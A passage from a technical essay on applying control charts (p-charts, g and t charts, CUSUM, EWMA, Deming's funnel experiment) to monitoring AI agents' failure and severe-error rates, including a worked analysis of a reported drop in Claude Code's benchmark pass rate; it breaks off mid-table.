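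But the frequencies are only approximate, because a 25-day baseline estimates the centre line with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. If the team's estimate is 7.6% instead of the true 8%, the upper limit is lower and the chart signals at 27 failures, which an unchanged agent reaches about twice a year. If the estimate is 8.4%, the chart signals at 29, and false alarms fall to one every two years. Two teams with identical agents could therefore follow the same procedure correctly and have false-alarm rates that differ by a factor of four.

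That is a good reason not to take "one in 370" as the false-alarm rate of any particular chart. In *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall propose separate phases for setting up, implementing, using and maintaining a chart. They acknowledge that some practical issues depend on the practitioner's judgment.

Teams that run agents can check their judgment sooner than most. In the 1939 foreword, Deming contrasted the industrial statistician, who soon learns whether a prediction was right because machines make parts by the thousand, with the agricultural researcher, who may wait years for enough harvests. An agent that handles 200 tasks a day is much closer to the industrial case. A team can record every signal, how much work the search took and whether it found a cause. Suppose the running example produced ten signals in a year and the team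 found causes for two. The binomial model predicts about one false signal from the upper limit, so eight signals without a known cause would mean that either the limits were too narrow for the agent's real variation or the searches were too shallow.

### A reported four-point fall in Claude Code

MarginLab's daily tracker of Claude Code shows why these choices matter. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* traces the tracker's origin to Anthropic's September 2025 report on earlier faults in its models.

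In late January 2026, the tracker put Claude Code's pass rate over the previous 30 days at 54%, from 655 runs, against a baseline of 58%. It labelled the fall statistically significant at the 95% level. The binomial sigma for 655 runs is

√(0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 655) = 1.93 percentage points

A fall of four points is therefore about 2.1 sigma. That exceeds the 1.96 sigma needed for significance at the 95% confidence level, but a control chart with the usual three-sigma limits would not have signalled, because its lower limit would have been 52.2%.

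The 2.1 sigma figure depends on assumptions, and changing them could raise or lower it. One assumption is that the 58% is known exactly. If it came from another 655 runs, both figures are uncertain, so sigma for the difference is 2.7 percentage points and the fall is only 1.5 sigma.

On the other hand, the tracker appears to repeat a fixed set of 50 tasks, and repeated benchmark runs of other coding agents had about half the variance that the binomial formula predicts. If the same applies here and the baseline is exact, the fall is 2.9 sigma. Allowing for uncertainty in the baseline as well brings it back to 2.1. The published percentages aren't enough to determine which figure is right, but the tracker's owner could estimate the variation from its daily results.

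The tracker also makes many comparisons, checking for a fall over the latest day, week and month and repeating the checks as new results arrive. If the binomial formula were right, an unchanged agent would be flagged for a significant daily fall on 2.5% of days, or about nine times a year, before counting the weekly and monthly checks. False flags on the monthly average would be less frequent but last longer, because each day's average shares most of its data with the previous day's. One commenter in the discussion on frontpage suggested correcting for multiple comparisons, which would have required stronger evidence before any single fall counted. Three-sigma limits are a rough version of that correction.

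Claude Code's users were not a reliable check either. Many in the discussion were sure that it had become worse, while others found it better than ever. One commenter, who runs a consumer product built on a language model, said he had many times announced improvements before they went live, and users immediately praised him for restoring the "missing" performance.

However, an engineer on Anthropic's Claude Code team did report a real fault in the discussion, writing that a problem with the harness had been introduced on 26 January and that the company had rolled it back on 28 January. The tracker did not necessarily detect this fault, because three days at 50 runs a day make up only 150 of the 655 runs. To lower the overall average by four points, the pass rate on those days would have had to fall by about 17 points, to roughly 41%. If it had fallen to 50%, the fault would account for less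 than half of the reported decline.

The fault was too short to explain the 30-day fall by itself unless it was severe. The rest could be chance, a baseline that was slightly too high, or another change. According to Feedbagel, the tracker always uses the latest release of Claude Code, so its harness can change at any time during the month, and the 655 runs may not all come from one process.

Whether a fall of 2.1 sigma deserved a search for its cause depends on what the search would cost. The tracker's owner estimated that 50 runs would cost $100 to $150 at the prices Anthropic charges developers, so another 655 would cost about $1,300 to $2,000. Half of them could use the current release of Claude Code and half an earlier one, on the same tasks and the same days. This could show whether a large part of the fall came from the harness, but it would not reveal a change in the model on Anthropic's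 servers, which would affect both halves equally. The search is cheap for a company with many developers who depend on the agent, so a two-sigma signal would be enough to justify it, though not enough to announce that the agent had become worse.

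## Charting rare, severe errors

Most of the 16 daily failures in the running example are ordinary ones, such as a wrong date or a missed requirement. Suppose about one run in 2,000 ends in something much worse, such as a deleted database or a payment to the wrong account. With 200 runs a day, that is one severe error every ten days on average. The main chart is no help in detecting a rise in these errors, because even a tenfold increase would add less than one failure a day to the usual 16.

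### A daily chart of mostly zeros

A p-chart of the severe errors alone would show zero on nine days out of ten. Its centre line is 0.05% and its lower limit is −0.42%, so no day can fall below the limit and signal an improvement. The upper limit is 0.52%, or 1.05 errors a day, so a day needs at least two severe errors to fall outside the limits.

That rule depends on how many runs the agent happens to handle each day. If it handled 183 instead of 200, the upper limit would fall just below one error, and every severe error would be a signal. Chan, Lin and colleagues (2002), in *Cumulative probability control charts for geometric and exponential process characteristics*, describe the same flaw in factory charts. They call a signal at every defect an overreaction to natural variation.

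The team could use longer subgroups, but they would have to be very long. Benneyan (2001), in *Design, Use, and Performance of Statistical Control Charts for Clinical Process Improvement*, gives rules for minimum subgroup size. One calls for at least five expected errors per subgroup, which here means 10,000 runs, or 50 days. A lower control limit above zero takes almost 18,000 runs, or 90 days. Benneyan also recommends at least 25 subgroups before concluding that a process is stable, which would take 3.4 years with 50-day subgroups. He calls it an "ironic dilemma" that better processes need more data to control them.

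### Counting the runs between errors

The alternative is to plot the gaps between errors. A g chart has one point for each error, and the point's height is the number of runs since the previous error, so higher points are better. Chan and colleagues trace the idea to a 1983 paper by Calvin.

If every run has the same probability *p* of a severe error, independently of the others, the gaps follow a geometric distribution:

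probability that a gap is longer than *n* runs = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The average gap is 1 ÷ *p*, and the standard deviation is almost as large as the average. With *x̄* as the average gap, the usual three-sigma limits, as *SPC Charts for Rare Events* gives them, are

*x̄* ± 3√(*x̄*(*x̄* + 1))

For this agent, *x̄* is 2,000 and the limits are about −4,000 and 8,000. If the agent completes 8,000 runs without a severe error, which takes 40 days, the team has a signal of improvement without waiting to plot the next error. But the lower limit is negative, so this chart can't signal that errors have become more frequent.

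The distribution is also very skewed, so three sigma doesn't have its usual meaning. An unchanged agent exceeds the upper limit on 1.8% of gaps, compared with 0.135% for one side of a normal distribution. Xie, Goh and Kuralmani, in *On optimal setting of control limits for geometric chart*, therefore reject three-sigma limits for these charts and recommend probability limits, which start from the false-signal rate the team wants. For a probability *a* on each side,

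lower limit = ln(1 − *a*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

upper limit = ln(*a*) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

With *a* at 0.135%, the limits are 2.7 and about 13,200 runs. The lower limit is now positive, but only gaps of one or two runs fall below it. If severe errors became ten times as common, the average gap would shrink to 200 runs, but only 1% of gaps would fall below the limit, so the team would see about 100 more severe errors before the chart signalled. A single run is the most likely gap even for an unchanged agent, so a fairly short gap is never unusual enough to signal a change.

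A chart with both limits can become slower to signal when the agent gets slightly worse, as Xie and colleagues showed for geometric charts in general. With these limits, the chart signals about once every 430 errors if the agent hasn't changed. If the error rate rose by half, the chart would signal about once every 650 errors, because very long gaps would almost disappear while very short ones would still be rare.

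Run rules need care for the same reason. About 63% of gaps are shorter than the average of 2,000 runs, so an unchanged agent would often have eight in a row below a centre line set at that average. The centre line for that rule should be the median, 1,386 runs.

### Measuring time instead of runs

A t chart plots the time between errors. If errors arrive independently at a constant rate, these times follow an exponential distribution, which is as skewed as the geometric. The standard remedy, which SigmaXL's *Control Chart Templates* credits to Nelson (1994), is to raise each time to the power 1/3.6. The transformed times are nearly symmetric, so an individuals chart works well for them.

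1. Raise each time *t* to the power 1/3.6, or about 0.278.
2. Compute the centre line and limits of an individuals chart from the transformed values.
3. Raise the centre line and limits to the power 3.6 to convert them back to days. If the lower limit was negative before this step, there isn't one.

ELFT's *T Chart Formula* (2025), a worksheet from an NHS trust in London, charts the days between 18 patient falls over four months. The centre line is 6.2 days and the limits are 0.3 and 32.2 days. The gaps ranged from 1 to 15 days, all within the limits, so the chart shows no signal.

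The agent averages ten days between severe errors, so the upper limit would be about 74 days and the lower limit less than a minute. The agent starts a run only about every seven minutes, so two errors would rarely be close enough together to fall below the lower limit, and the transformation doesn't solve the problem of detecting deterioration.

For an agent, counting the runs between errors is usually better than measuring the time between them. If traffic doubled to 400 runs a day, the average time between errors would fall to five days with no change in the agent, while the average number of runs would stay at 2,000. *SPC Charts for Rare Events* describes a related problem in data on 2,193 births, 16 of which involved a dangerous lack of oxygen. The g chart needed 518 births without a case to signal an improvement, and the t chart needed at least 190 days. The text calls the t chart's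 limit unnaturally wide and suggests that a t chart may not suit separate cases like these.

Measuring the time between errors makes sense when the risk depends on hours of operation, as with an agent that monitors a server continuously, or when nobody has recorded the number of runs. The log then has to record the times of errors precisely enough to separate them, because a t chart doesn't work with a gap of zero.

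### Waiting for the third error

One short gap is weak evidence, but several close together are much stronger. Albers, in *Negative Binomial charts for monitoring high-quality processes*, analyses charts that wait for several errors before plotting a point. With three errors, the team counts the runs until the third one, compares the total with a lower limit, and then starts again. The probability that an unchanged agent reaches its third error within *n* runs is approximately

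1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ² ÷ 2), where λ = *np*

Setting the false-alarm probability to 0.135% gives a limit of 423 runs for the third error. If severe errors became ten times as common, the third error would arrive within that limit about 35% of the time, whereas a single gap between errors would fall within its own limit 1% of the time.

This comparison slightly understates the advantage, because the new chart plots only one point for every three errors and so has fewer chances to give a false signal. To make the charts comparable, Albers allows each the same number of false signals per error, which triples the allowed probability of a false signal at each point on the new chart. The limit becomes 626 runs, and after a tenfold rise in the error rate, the third error falls within that limit 61% of the time.

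Even this is probably too cautious. A 0.135% chance per point means a false alarm about every two years on a daily chart. A g chart for this agent has a point only every ten days, and a chart of third errors has one only every thirty, so the same chance per point would produce false alarms much less often. The next table converts everything to calendar time at 200 runs a day, with each wait measured from the start of a new count.

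| The team gets a signal when | Average wait for a false alarm | Average wait if errors double | Average wait if errors rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next error comes within 2 runs | 27 years | 6.8 years | 100 days |
| The third error comes within 423 runs | 61 years | 4.5 years | 8.5 days |
| Two errors fall on one day (the p-chart) | 215 days | 57 days | 3.8 days |
| The next error comes within 95 runs | 215 days | 55 days | 2.6 days |
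| The third error comes within 2,570 runs | 215 days | 32 days | 3.0 days |

A team whose agent sends payments would surely accept more than one false alarm in 27 years. The last three rules each give one false alarm about every seven months. At that rate, the rule that uses a single gap detects a tenfold rise fastest, and the rule that waits for the third error detects a doubling in little more than half the time the others take. Albers found more generally that the smaller the rise, the more errors the chart should wait for.

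*SPC Charts for Rare Events* recommends using a p-chart to detect deterioration and a g chart to detect improvement. This is good advice when the g chart has three-sigma limits and cannot signal deterioration. But if its lower limit is chosen to detect deterioration, a chart of the gaps between errors does so at least as well as a p-chart. It also avoids grouping errors by day, which caneparate two errors that occur an hour apart on either side of midnight.

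Albers sees little use in allowing more than a 1% chance of a false signal per error, which for this agent would mean one false alarm in 1,000 days. But if the error rate doubled, the chart of third errors would then need about 20 severe errors to signal, compared with about six under the looser limit of 2,570 runs. The looser limit is easier to defend if each error is a wrong payment.

All these figures depend on knowing the true error rate, which teams seldom do when errors are rare. Ten severe errors in 20,000 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 1,100 to one in 4,200. Albers calculates how many baseline errors a team needs to have at most a 20% chance that the average wait between false alarms is more than 20% shorter than intended. For a chart of third errors, it needs about 100. This agent would take almost three years to produce that many, and its owner would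 probably have replaced the model by then.

A team that cannot wait can compute the limits from an error rate it is willing to tolerate. A signal is then evidence that the agent's error rate is above the tolerated rate, but it doesn't show that the agent has changed.

### How many clean runs it takes to claim a low rate

After adding a safeguard, the team will want to know when it can say that severe errors are rarer than one in 2,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 2,000, the chance of *n* runs without an error would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To make the claim with 95% confidence, the team needs enough clean runs to bring that chance down to 5%:

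*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

This is the rule of three. For a rate of one in 2,000, it gives 5,990 runs, or about 30 days at 200 runs a day. The rule also gives an upper limit on the rate. After *n* runs without an error, the rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*, so one clean day of 200 runs shows only that the rate is probably below 1.5%.

Wheeler (2011) writes in *Working with Rare Events* that zero counts "contain no real information", which is nearly true of a single day but not of a whole month without severe errors. On any one day, the chance of no severe errors is 90% at the original rate and still 82% at twice that rate.

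The upper limit of the g chart uses the same calculation with a stricter standard. An agent whose error rate has not changed has a 5% chance of 6,000 clean runs in a row, a 1.8% chance of 8,000 and a 0.135% chance of 13,200.

The team has to decide in advance which 6,000 runs will count. If it restarts the count after every error, an agent that still fails once in 2,000 runs has an 87% chance of completing 6,000 error-free runs in a row within a year. A team that wants to allow for one error should plan on about 9,500 runs.

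The runs also have to resemble the work the agent will do, so 30 repeats of the same 200 test tasks would not be enough.

The chart also depends on how well the grader recognises severe errors. If it misses a fifth of them, the team needs 7,500 runs with no reported error. False reports are a bigger problem. A grader that wrongly flags 2% of good runs would produce about 40 false reports for every real severe error, and the team would almost never see 6,000 runs without a report. A person should therefore confirm each report before it goes on the chart. For actions such as deletions and payments, a fixed check against the database or the bank's records is usually more reliable than a model's judgement.

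### Several errors with one cause

The calculations so far treat errors as independent. *The RAREEVENTS Procedure*, a manual for the SAS statistics program, says its charts require that one event not affect the probability of another and that the probability stay roughly constant. An agent's errors can easily violate this assumption. If a supplier's record contains the wrong account number, the agent may send twelve wrong payments in an afternoon. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (Parakulum and Li, 2025) gives an example from circuit boards, where poor soldering conditions can make neighbouring components fail together.

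A chart of gaps would correctly signal during that afternoon, because the errors have a specific cause that someone can fix. But the team would cause harm later if it used all twelve errors to compute its limits.

Suppose a baseline of 20,000 runs contains 20 errors in ten incidents: nine single errors and one burst of eleven. The average gap between errors is 1,000 runs, which puts the three-sigma upper limit at about 4,000. But incidents come 2,000 runs apart on average, so even if the agent has not changed, each gap between incidents has a 13.5% chance of exceeding the limit and falsely signaling improvement.

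Clustering weakens the rule of three even more. If errors occur once in 2,000 runs overall but arrive in bursts of five, a burst starts only once in 10,000 runs. The chance of 6,000 clean runs is then 55%, not 5%. The team would need 30,000 clean runs, or 150 days, to make the same claim.

It is better to plot one point per incident and record the number of errors in each incident separately. The team should combine errors into one incident only when an investigation has found that they share a cause. Automatically merging all errors from the same day would remove the short gaps between errors that are the chart's main evidence of deterioration.

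### Investigating an error without concluding that the rate has changed

One objection to charting severe errors is that if an agent deletes a customer's database, people should find out why before they consult a control chart.

The objection is right about investigating severe errors, because the economic case for leaving points inside the limits alone does not apply to them. This agent makes about 36 severe errors a year, and reading 36 transcripts costs very little compared with the damage from one deleted database. The team also has to repair the harm, tell the customer and check whether the same fault is still active, whether or not the error rate has changed. How much the team can learn about the agent from one failure is a separate question.

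The next claim, that the agent has become worse, requires the chart. Quality Digest describes a plant that had eight chemical spills in 55 months, or about one every seven months. Any month with a spill is therefore almost seven times the monthly average, so that ratio alone doesn't show that spills have become more frequent. On a chart of monthly counts, the upper limit would be about 1.3, so one spill would not be a signal, though the plant would still have to clean it up and find out what leaked.

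An agent's team can confuse the two questions in the same way. Suppose the agent sends a wrong payment the day after a model update, and the investigation finds that the agent matched the supplier by name and never compared the account number. Adding that comparison is sensible whether or not the update had any effect. Going back to the old model makes sense only if the update raised the error rate. The old model would also have had about a 10% chance of a severe error that day, so one error is weak evidence that the update raised the rate. A second wrong payment within 95 runs would be much stronger evidence.

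A stable error rate can still be too high. If an agent makes wrong payments at a stable rate of 36 a year, its owner should change how it works, for example by requiring a person to approve every payment to a new account.

Such a safeguard can also give the team more events to chart. If the approval step blocks an attempted wrong payment in one run out of 50, the team has four events a day instead of one every ten days. Blocked attempts are only a substitute for actual severe errors, since the errors that get past the safeguard may have different causes. The team should therefore keep charting actual severe errors too, even though that chart will take much longer to show a change.

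## Catching slow drift and deciding when to recompute the limits

A three-sigma chart treats each day separately, so it is slow to reveal a small, lasting change. Suppose the agent's failure rate rises from 8% to 11% and stays there. The average day now has 22 failures instead of 16, but only about one day in nine reaches the 28 failures needed for a signal. There is an even chance that the chart will give no signal in the first six days. Several days in a row with 21 to 24 failures would be good evidence of a change, and two other kinds of chart use this evidence by carrying information from one day to the next.

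### The cumulative sum chart

The British statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum chart in 1954. It keeps a running total of how far each day's failures exceed a reference value, and the total never goes below zero:

new sum = max(0, old sum + today's failures − reference value)

The team first decides which rise it wants to detect, here from 8% to 11%. The reference value lies about halfway between the two average counts, 16 and 22. Parakulum and Li (2025), in *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Simultaneous Monitoring of Mean and Variance*, give the general form from which the exact value follows. Each new result adds the logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability of that result after the change divided by its probability before the change. For a day with *X* failures in 200 runs, that is

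*X* ln(0.11 ÷ 0.08) + (200 − *X*) ln(0.89 ÷ 0.92) = 0.352*X* − 6.63

Dividing by 0.352 gives *X* − 18.9, so the reference value is 18.9. A day with more than 18.9 failures is more likely at a failure rate of 11% than at 8%, so it raises the sum, while a day with fewer lowers it. If traffic varies, the team subtracts 9.43% of each day's runs instead of a fixed 18.9.

The chart signals when the sum exceeds a limit. A normal approximation suggests a limit near 11 for one false signal a year, but failure counts are skewed towards high values, and with binomial probabilities a limit of 11 gives about 1.5. A limit of 12 gives about one a year, the same as the upper three-sigma limit. Here are six days after a rise to 11%:

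| Day | Failures | Failures − 18.9 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | −1.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 21 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 22 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 19 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 24 | 5.1 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 23 | 4.1 | 14.5 |

The sum passes 12 on the sixth day, although no day came near 28 failures. The sum also gives a rough date and size for the change. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, estimates the new level by dividing the sum by the number of days since it was last zero and adding the result to the reference value. Here that is 18.9 + 14.5 ÷ 5 = 21.8 failures a day, or 10.9%, starting around day two, so the team can begin looking for the cause there.

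The next table compares the two charts when each gives about one false signal a year. The delays for the cumulative sum are approximate and assume the sum starts at zero.

| Failure rate rises from 8% to | Average days to signal, three-sigma limit | Average days to signal, cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23 | 9 |
| 11% | 9.1 | 4.6 |
| 12% | 4.6 | 3 |
| 16% | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The cumulative sum chart detects a rise in the error rate to 11% in half the time the three-sigma chart takes, which avoids about 27 failed runs each time. If the error rate doubles, the three-sigma chart is slightly faster. Zwetsloot and colleagues support the common advice to run both charts together, and note that three-sigma charts are usually better for detecting short disturbances such as an outage. Running both produces up to two false signals a year instead of one.

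### What the two settings do

The reference value determines which changes the chart detects best. To tune the chart for a rise to 9%, the team would use a reference value of 17 and would need a limit of about 26 to keep false signals at one a year. That chart would detect a rise to 9% in about 23 days, compared with about 34 for the first chart, but it would take nearly six days to detect a rise to 11%. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend designing the chart for the smallest change that matters in practice.

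A higher limit produces fewer false signals but takes longer to detect a real change. In this example, raising the limit by one failure lengthens the average wait for a false signal by about 40% and delays detection of a rise to 11% by about eight hours.

A second sum can detect improvement, or a grader that has stopped catching errors. To detect a fall from 8% to 5%, it adds 12.8 minus the number of failures each day and, like the first sum, never goes below zero.

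After a fault, the team should reset the sum, because otherwise it can keep signalling for days after the problem has gone. A single outage day with 40 failures adds 21 to the sum, which then falls by only about three a day at the normal failure rate. If the team isn't sure that its repair worked, it can restart the sum at 6, half the limit, instead of zero. An agent still failing on 11% of runs would then produce a signal in about three days instead of 4.6. The textbook chapter reports that, on a standard chart, this head start shortens the average wait to detect a one-sigma shift from 10.4 points to 6.4, while the average wait for a false signal falls only from 465 points to 430.

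### The exponentially weighted moving average

The other chart plots a weighted average in which recent days count most. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* traces it to a 1959 paper by Roberts. Each day,

new average = *λ* × today's failures + (1 − *λ*) × old average

The average starts at the centre line, which is 16. The setting *λ* is between 0 and 1. If it is 0.2, today counts for 20% of the average, yesterday for 16% and the day before for 12.8%. On day *i*, the limits are

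16 ± *L* × *σ* × √(*λ* ÷ (2 − *λ*) × (1 − (1 − *λ*)²ⁱ))

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of a day's count, 3.84 failures, and *L* sets the width of the limits. The last factor narrows the limits in the first few days, when the average has had little time to move, and soon approaches 1.

The textbook chapter pairs *λ* = 0.2 with *L* = 2.938, which for normally distributed data gives a false signal every 465 points. For this agent, the limits settle at 12.2 and 19.8. Over the same six days, the average is 16.2, 17.2, 18.1, 18.3, 19.4 and 20.2, so this chart also signals on day six. It would take roughly five days on average to detect a rise to 11%.

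A larger *λ* makes the chart more like a three-sigma chart, and at *λ* = 1 the two are identical. In the textbook chapter's calculations, a chart with *λ* = 0.2 takes 10.4 points to detect a lasting shift of one sigma and 2.4 to detect a shift of three sigma. With *λ* = 0.4, the figures are 12.7 and 1.95. A three-sigma chart takes 43.9 and 2.0, so the chart with *λ* = 0.4 detects large shifts about as quickly.

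The two methods are about equally fast. The moving average is easier to explain because the plotted value is a failure count, and one chart covers both increases and decreases. The cumulative sum is better at estimating the new level. On day six it gives 21.8 failures a day, while the moving average is only at 20.2 because it still includes older days with fewer failures. Montana State University points out that rules about runs of points on one side of the centre line don't work on a moving average, because neighbouring points share most of their data.

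### Small errors in the baseline matter more

Both charts add up small differences from the baseline, so they also add up any error in the baseline itself. Suppose the true rate is 8%. A cumulative sum chart designed to detect a three-point rise will give nearly three false signals a year if a 25-day baseline puts the centre line at 7.6%, but about one every three years if the baseline puts it at 8.4%. The false-signal rate differs by a factor of about eight between these two estimates, compared with four for the three-sigma chart.

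Overdispersion has a similar effect. If the mix of tasks raises the standard deviation of the daily rate from 1.92 to 2.44 percentage points, a limit of 12 gives about five false signals a year. Raising the limit to about 19 reduces false signals to one a year, but detecting a rise to 11% then takes about a week.

Zwetsloot and colleagues say that a chart needs an impractically large baseline to perform as it would if the true values were known. One remedy is to widen the limits to allow for uncertainty in the baseline estimates. In the textbook chapter's example, with 100 baseline points, *L* has to rise from 2.938 to 3.384 to give 90% confidence that false signals are at least 465 points apart on average. For most agents, it is simpler to start with the three-sigma chart and add a cumulative sum chart once the baseline reaches about 50 days.

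### When an upgrade calls for new limits

Suppose the team replaces the model and the agent's failure rate falls from 8% to 5%. If the rate later climbed back to 8%, that would be 60% more failures than the new model's usual level, but it would look normal on a chart that still used the old limits. With limits based on 5%, the chart would signal at 20 failures and would take between five and six days on average to detect the return to 8%.

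Recomputing limits too readily causes the opposite problem. Wheeler, in *When Do I Recalculate My Limits?*, passes on four questions used by Perry Regier of Dow Chemical:

1. Do the data behave distinctly differently from before?
2. Does the team know why?
3. Is the new behaviour desirable?
4. Does the team intend and expect it to continue?

New limits are justified only if all four answers are yes. If the first answer is no, the old limits still work. If any of the others is no, the team should be looking for a cause or removing one.

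These questions suggest a procedure for upgrades. The team marks the release date on the chart and keeps the old limits to see whether the new model has changed the failure rate. If the rate has clearly fallen, the team starts a new baseline from the release date. If it has risen, the team should fix the agent or return to the old model, because new limits would make the higher rate look normal. The team can still set new limits after a rise if the owner knowingly accepts it, for example because the new model is much cheaper or the agent has taken on harder work. In that case, the third question applies to the whole change, not just the failure rate.

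If the chart shows no difference, the old limits can stay, but the team should check them again after a few weeks because the new model may fail on different tasks or vary more from day to day, even if its average error rate is similar.

*Making data count* (2019), a guide for hospital staff from NHS England and NHS Improvement, gives similar advice in a flow chart and adds that the change must have lasted for enough data points before the limits are recomputed. Its example uses 15 rolls of a die, followed by 12 more rolls with 20 added to each score to represent a successful new treatment. Limits computed from only the first four of the higher scores produced three signals by the end of the series, although nothing had changed after the jump. Keeping the old limits can also hide a later change. When the scores later fell by about eight points, the fall was visible only with limits based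 on the improved process.

### How much data, and what to do meanwhile

Wheeler says that limits begin to stabilise with 15 to 20 values, that limits based on fewer should be treated as temporary, and that there is little point in revising them after 50. For the upgraded agent, the standard error of the centre line would be about 0.6 percentage points after a week, 0.3 after 20 days and 0.2 after 50.

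If the team has no reason to think that day-to-day variation has changed, Wheeler allows it to combine the old measure of variation with the new average. This saves time for an agent with overdispersion, because the extra variation takes longer to estimate than the average does. The team still needs to check later whether the variation has changed, since a new model might do better on the hard tasks that caused much of it.

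Temporary limits should allow for the uncertain centre line. Suppose the new model fails on 48 of its first 1,000 runs, or 4.8%. The sigma for one day is 1.51 percentage points, and the standard error of the five-day average is 0.68. Together they give

√(1.51² + 0.68²) = 1.66 points

The temporary upper limit is therefore 4.8 + 3 × 1.66 = 9.8%, and the chart signals at 20 failures. Treating the 4.8% as exact would lower that threshold to 19. The difference is small, so even five days of data can reveal a serious fault.

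Temporary limits can't reveal a fault that was there from the first day. To find one, the team needs to compare the new model with the old one. It can run both versions on the same saved tasks before the release and keep the old version on half the live traffic for two weeks afterwards. With 1,400 runs each, the difference between the two failure rates has a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points, so a real difference of three points would usually be clear. Splitting the live traffic also exposes both versions to the same days and outages, unlike a comparison with last month's chart. The drawback is that half the customers get the worse version for those two weeks.

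Self-starting charts begin after a few points and update their estimates after every point that doesn't trigger a signal. Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that these charts rest on strict assumptions that can be impossible to verify, and that their performance depends on the early estimates. They also mention Bayesian charts, which could start from the old model's results, but say the benefits are not yet well understood. A team could use either type right after a release, provided it goes back and examines the whole period once it has enough data.

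### Releases that come faster than baselines

If a team changes its agent every week, no version reaches 15 daily points. Brown's tracker of coding agents set each model's baseline from its first 14 days, so with weekly changes it would never have finished a baseline.

The team can instead treat the stream of releases as part of the process. On this view, an ordinary release is a common cause, and only an unusually bad one is a special cause. Suppose weekly releases move the agent's true failure rate around 8% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Sampling noise for a week's 1,400 runs is 0.73 points, so the weekly rate has a standard deviation of

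√(0.73² + 1²) = 1.24 points

and limits of 4.3% and 11.7%. These limits would catch a disastrous release but not a mildly bad one. They also take about five months to establish at one point per release.

This works only if the releases vary around a constant level. If each release's effect adds to those of earlier releases, the failure rate can drift further and further from where it started. For example, if the changes are independent and each has a standard deviation of one percentage point, the failure rate's standard deviation would be five points after 25 releases. No fixed band describes such a process, so the team should instead chart the change at each release, measured by running the old and new versions on the same test tasks. The changes may stay within a stable range even when the failure rate doesn't.

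A team that can do neither should release less often, or compute its limits from a failure rate it is willing to tolerate, as it might for rare errors.

### Fixed and moving limits

An agent with a memory can change without a new release, and the way people use it can change too. People who come to trust an agent may give it harder work, which raises its failure rate even if the agent has not become worse. One response is to recompute the limits continually from a moving window, such as the last 25 days.

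The May 2026 simulation by Helm and colleagues shows the appeal of moving limits. Fixed limits flagged the agents' useful learning as a departure from normal, while moving limits mostly did not. On questions whose correct answers changed from time to time, agents that kept their first answers fell to about 20% accuracy, roughly the level of guessing, while agents that updated their memories stayed much more accurate.

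The simulation didn't chart a failure rate, so this is weaker evidence against fixed limits on one. On a chart of failures, learning should lower the rate, so it would cross the lower limit and the team would see it as good news. The simulation was also simpler than a real service, and the method calculated each plotted value from data across the whole run, including later steps, which a live monitor wouldn't have.

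Moving limits can absorb gradual deterioration, which is a serious weakness. They also give the team only a limited time to notice a sudden change. Helm and colleagues prove, for independent observations, that once the window contains only data from after a lasting shift, the chart is no more likely to signal than if the shift had never happened. *Your control chart might be hiding a process shift right now*, by the statistical software maker JMP, warns of the same problem when software recalculates limits with every new point. The warning is sound, but its claim that fixed limits would detect a 1.5-sigma shift in roughly five points is optimistic for the three-sigma rule alone, which takes 15 on average.

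A team that uses moving limits should therefore keep a fixed reference beside them. The option that takes the least extra work is a cumulative sum of the same live failures against the original 8%, adjusted where possible for task difficulty. It needs no extra runs, but someone must investigate each signal and use Regier's four questions to decide whether to accept a new level. The team should record each decision and compare the new level with both the original and the previous one.

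A frozen set of test tasks is a better reference when users are changing, because their requests can't affect it, but it costs more. MarginLab's estimate for its coding tests implies $2 to $3 a run, so running 200 tasks once a week would cost about $21,000 to $31,000 a year. Simpler tasks should cost much less. The set will also grow less like the live work. When replacing the set, the team should run the old and new versions together for several weeks, so it can tell whether a higher error rate comes from harder tasks or a worse agent.

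## When the chart shows no signal: how adjusting the prompt can make results worse

On a day with no signal, the running example still has about 16 failed runs, and someone can read each transcript to see what went wrong. The obvious response is to add a line to the system prompt forbidding the mistake. Doing this after each failure is called prompt patching. When the error rate is stable, prompt patching is tampering, which Deming demonstrated can do harm.

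### The funnel experiment

Someone drops a marble through a funnel onto a sheet with a target on it and marks where the marble stops. The marble rarely stops in the same place twice, so after each drop the person may move the funnel to try to bring the next marble closer. Olsen (2007), in *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited*, notes that Deming attributed the demonstration to Lloyd Nelson, and gives its four rules:

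1. Leave the funnel over the target.
2. Measure the miss and move the funnel that distance in the opposite direction from its current position.
3. Measure the miss and put the funnel that distance from the target on the opposite side.
4. Put the funnel directly over the spot where the last marble stopped.

Rule 2 appeals to many people. Olsen teaches the experiment with a toy dart gun. When the first dart lands to the right of the line, some of the class usually tell the shooter to aim left.

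Let *z*ₖ be the miss on drop *k*, and let *e*ₖ be the marble's scatter on that drop. The scatter averages zero, has variance σ² and is independent from drop to drop. Under rule 1, the miss is the scatter, so its variance is σ².

Under rule 2, suppose the funnel is at position *f*ₖ. The miss is *f*ₖ + *e*ₖ, and moving the funnel back by that amount puts it at −*e*ₖ. The next miss is therefore

*z*ₖ₊₁ = *e*ₖ₊₁ − *e*ₖ

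Each result now includes the previous drop's random deviation as well as its own. The two are independent, so their variances add up to 2σ², and the standard deviation is 41% larger than if nobody had moved the funnel.

Rule 3 gives *z*ₖ₊₁ = *e*ₖ₊₁ − *z*ₖ, and rule 4 gives *z*ₖ₊₁ = *e*ₖ₊₁ + *z*ₖ. In both cases each miss includes the scatter of every earlier drop, so the variance after *k* drops is *k*σ², which grows without limit. The marble swings from side to side under rule 3 and wanders away under rule 4.

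The University of Alberta's *The Funnel Experiment* works through fifteen drops with the same scatter under every rule. Here are the misses for six of them:

| Drop | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
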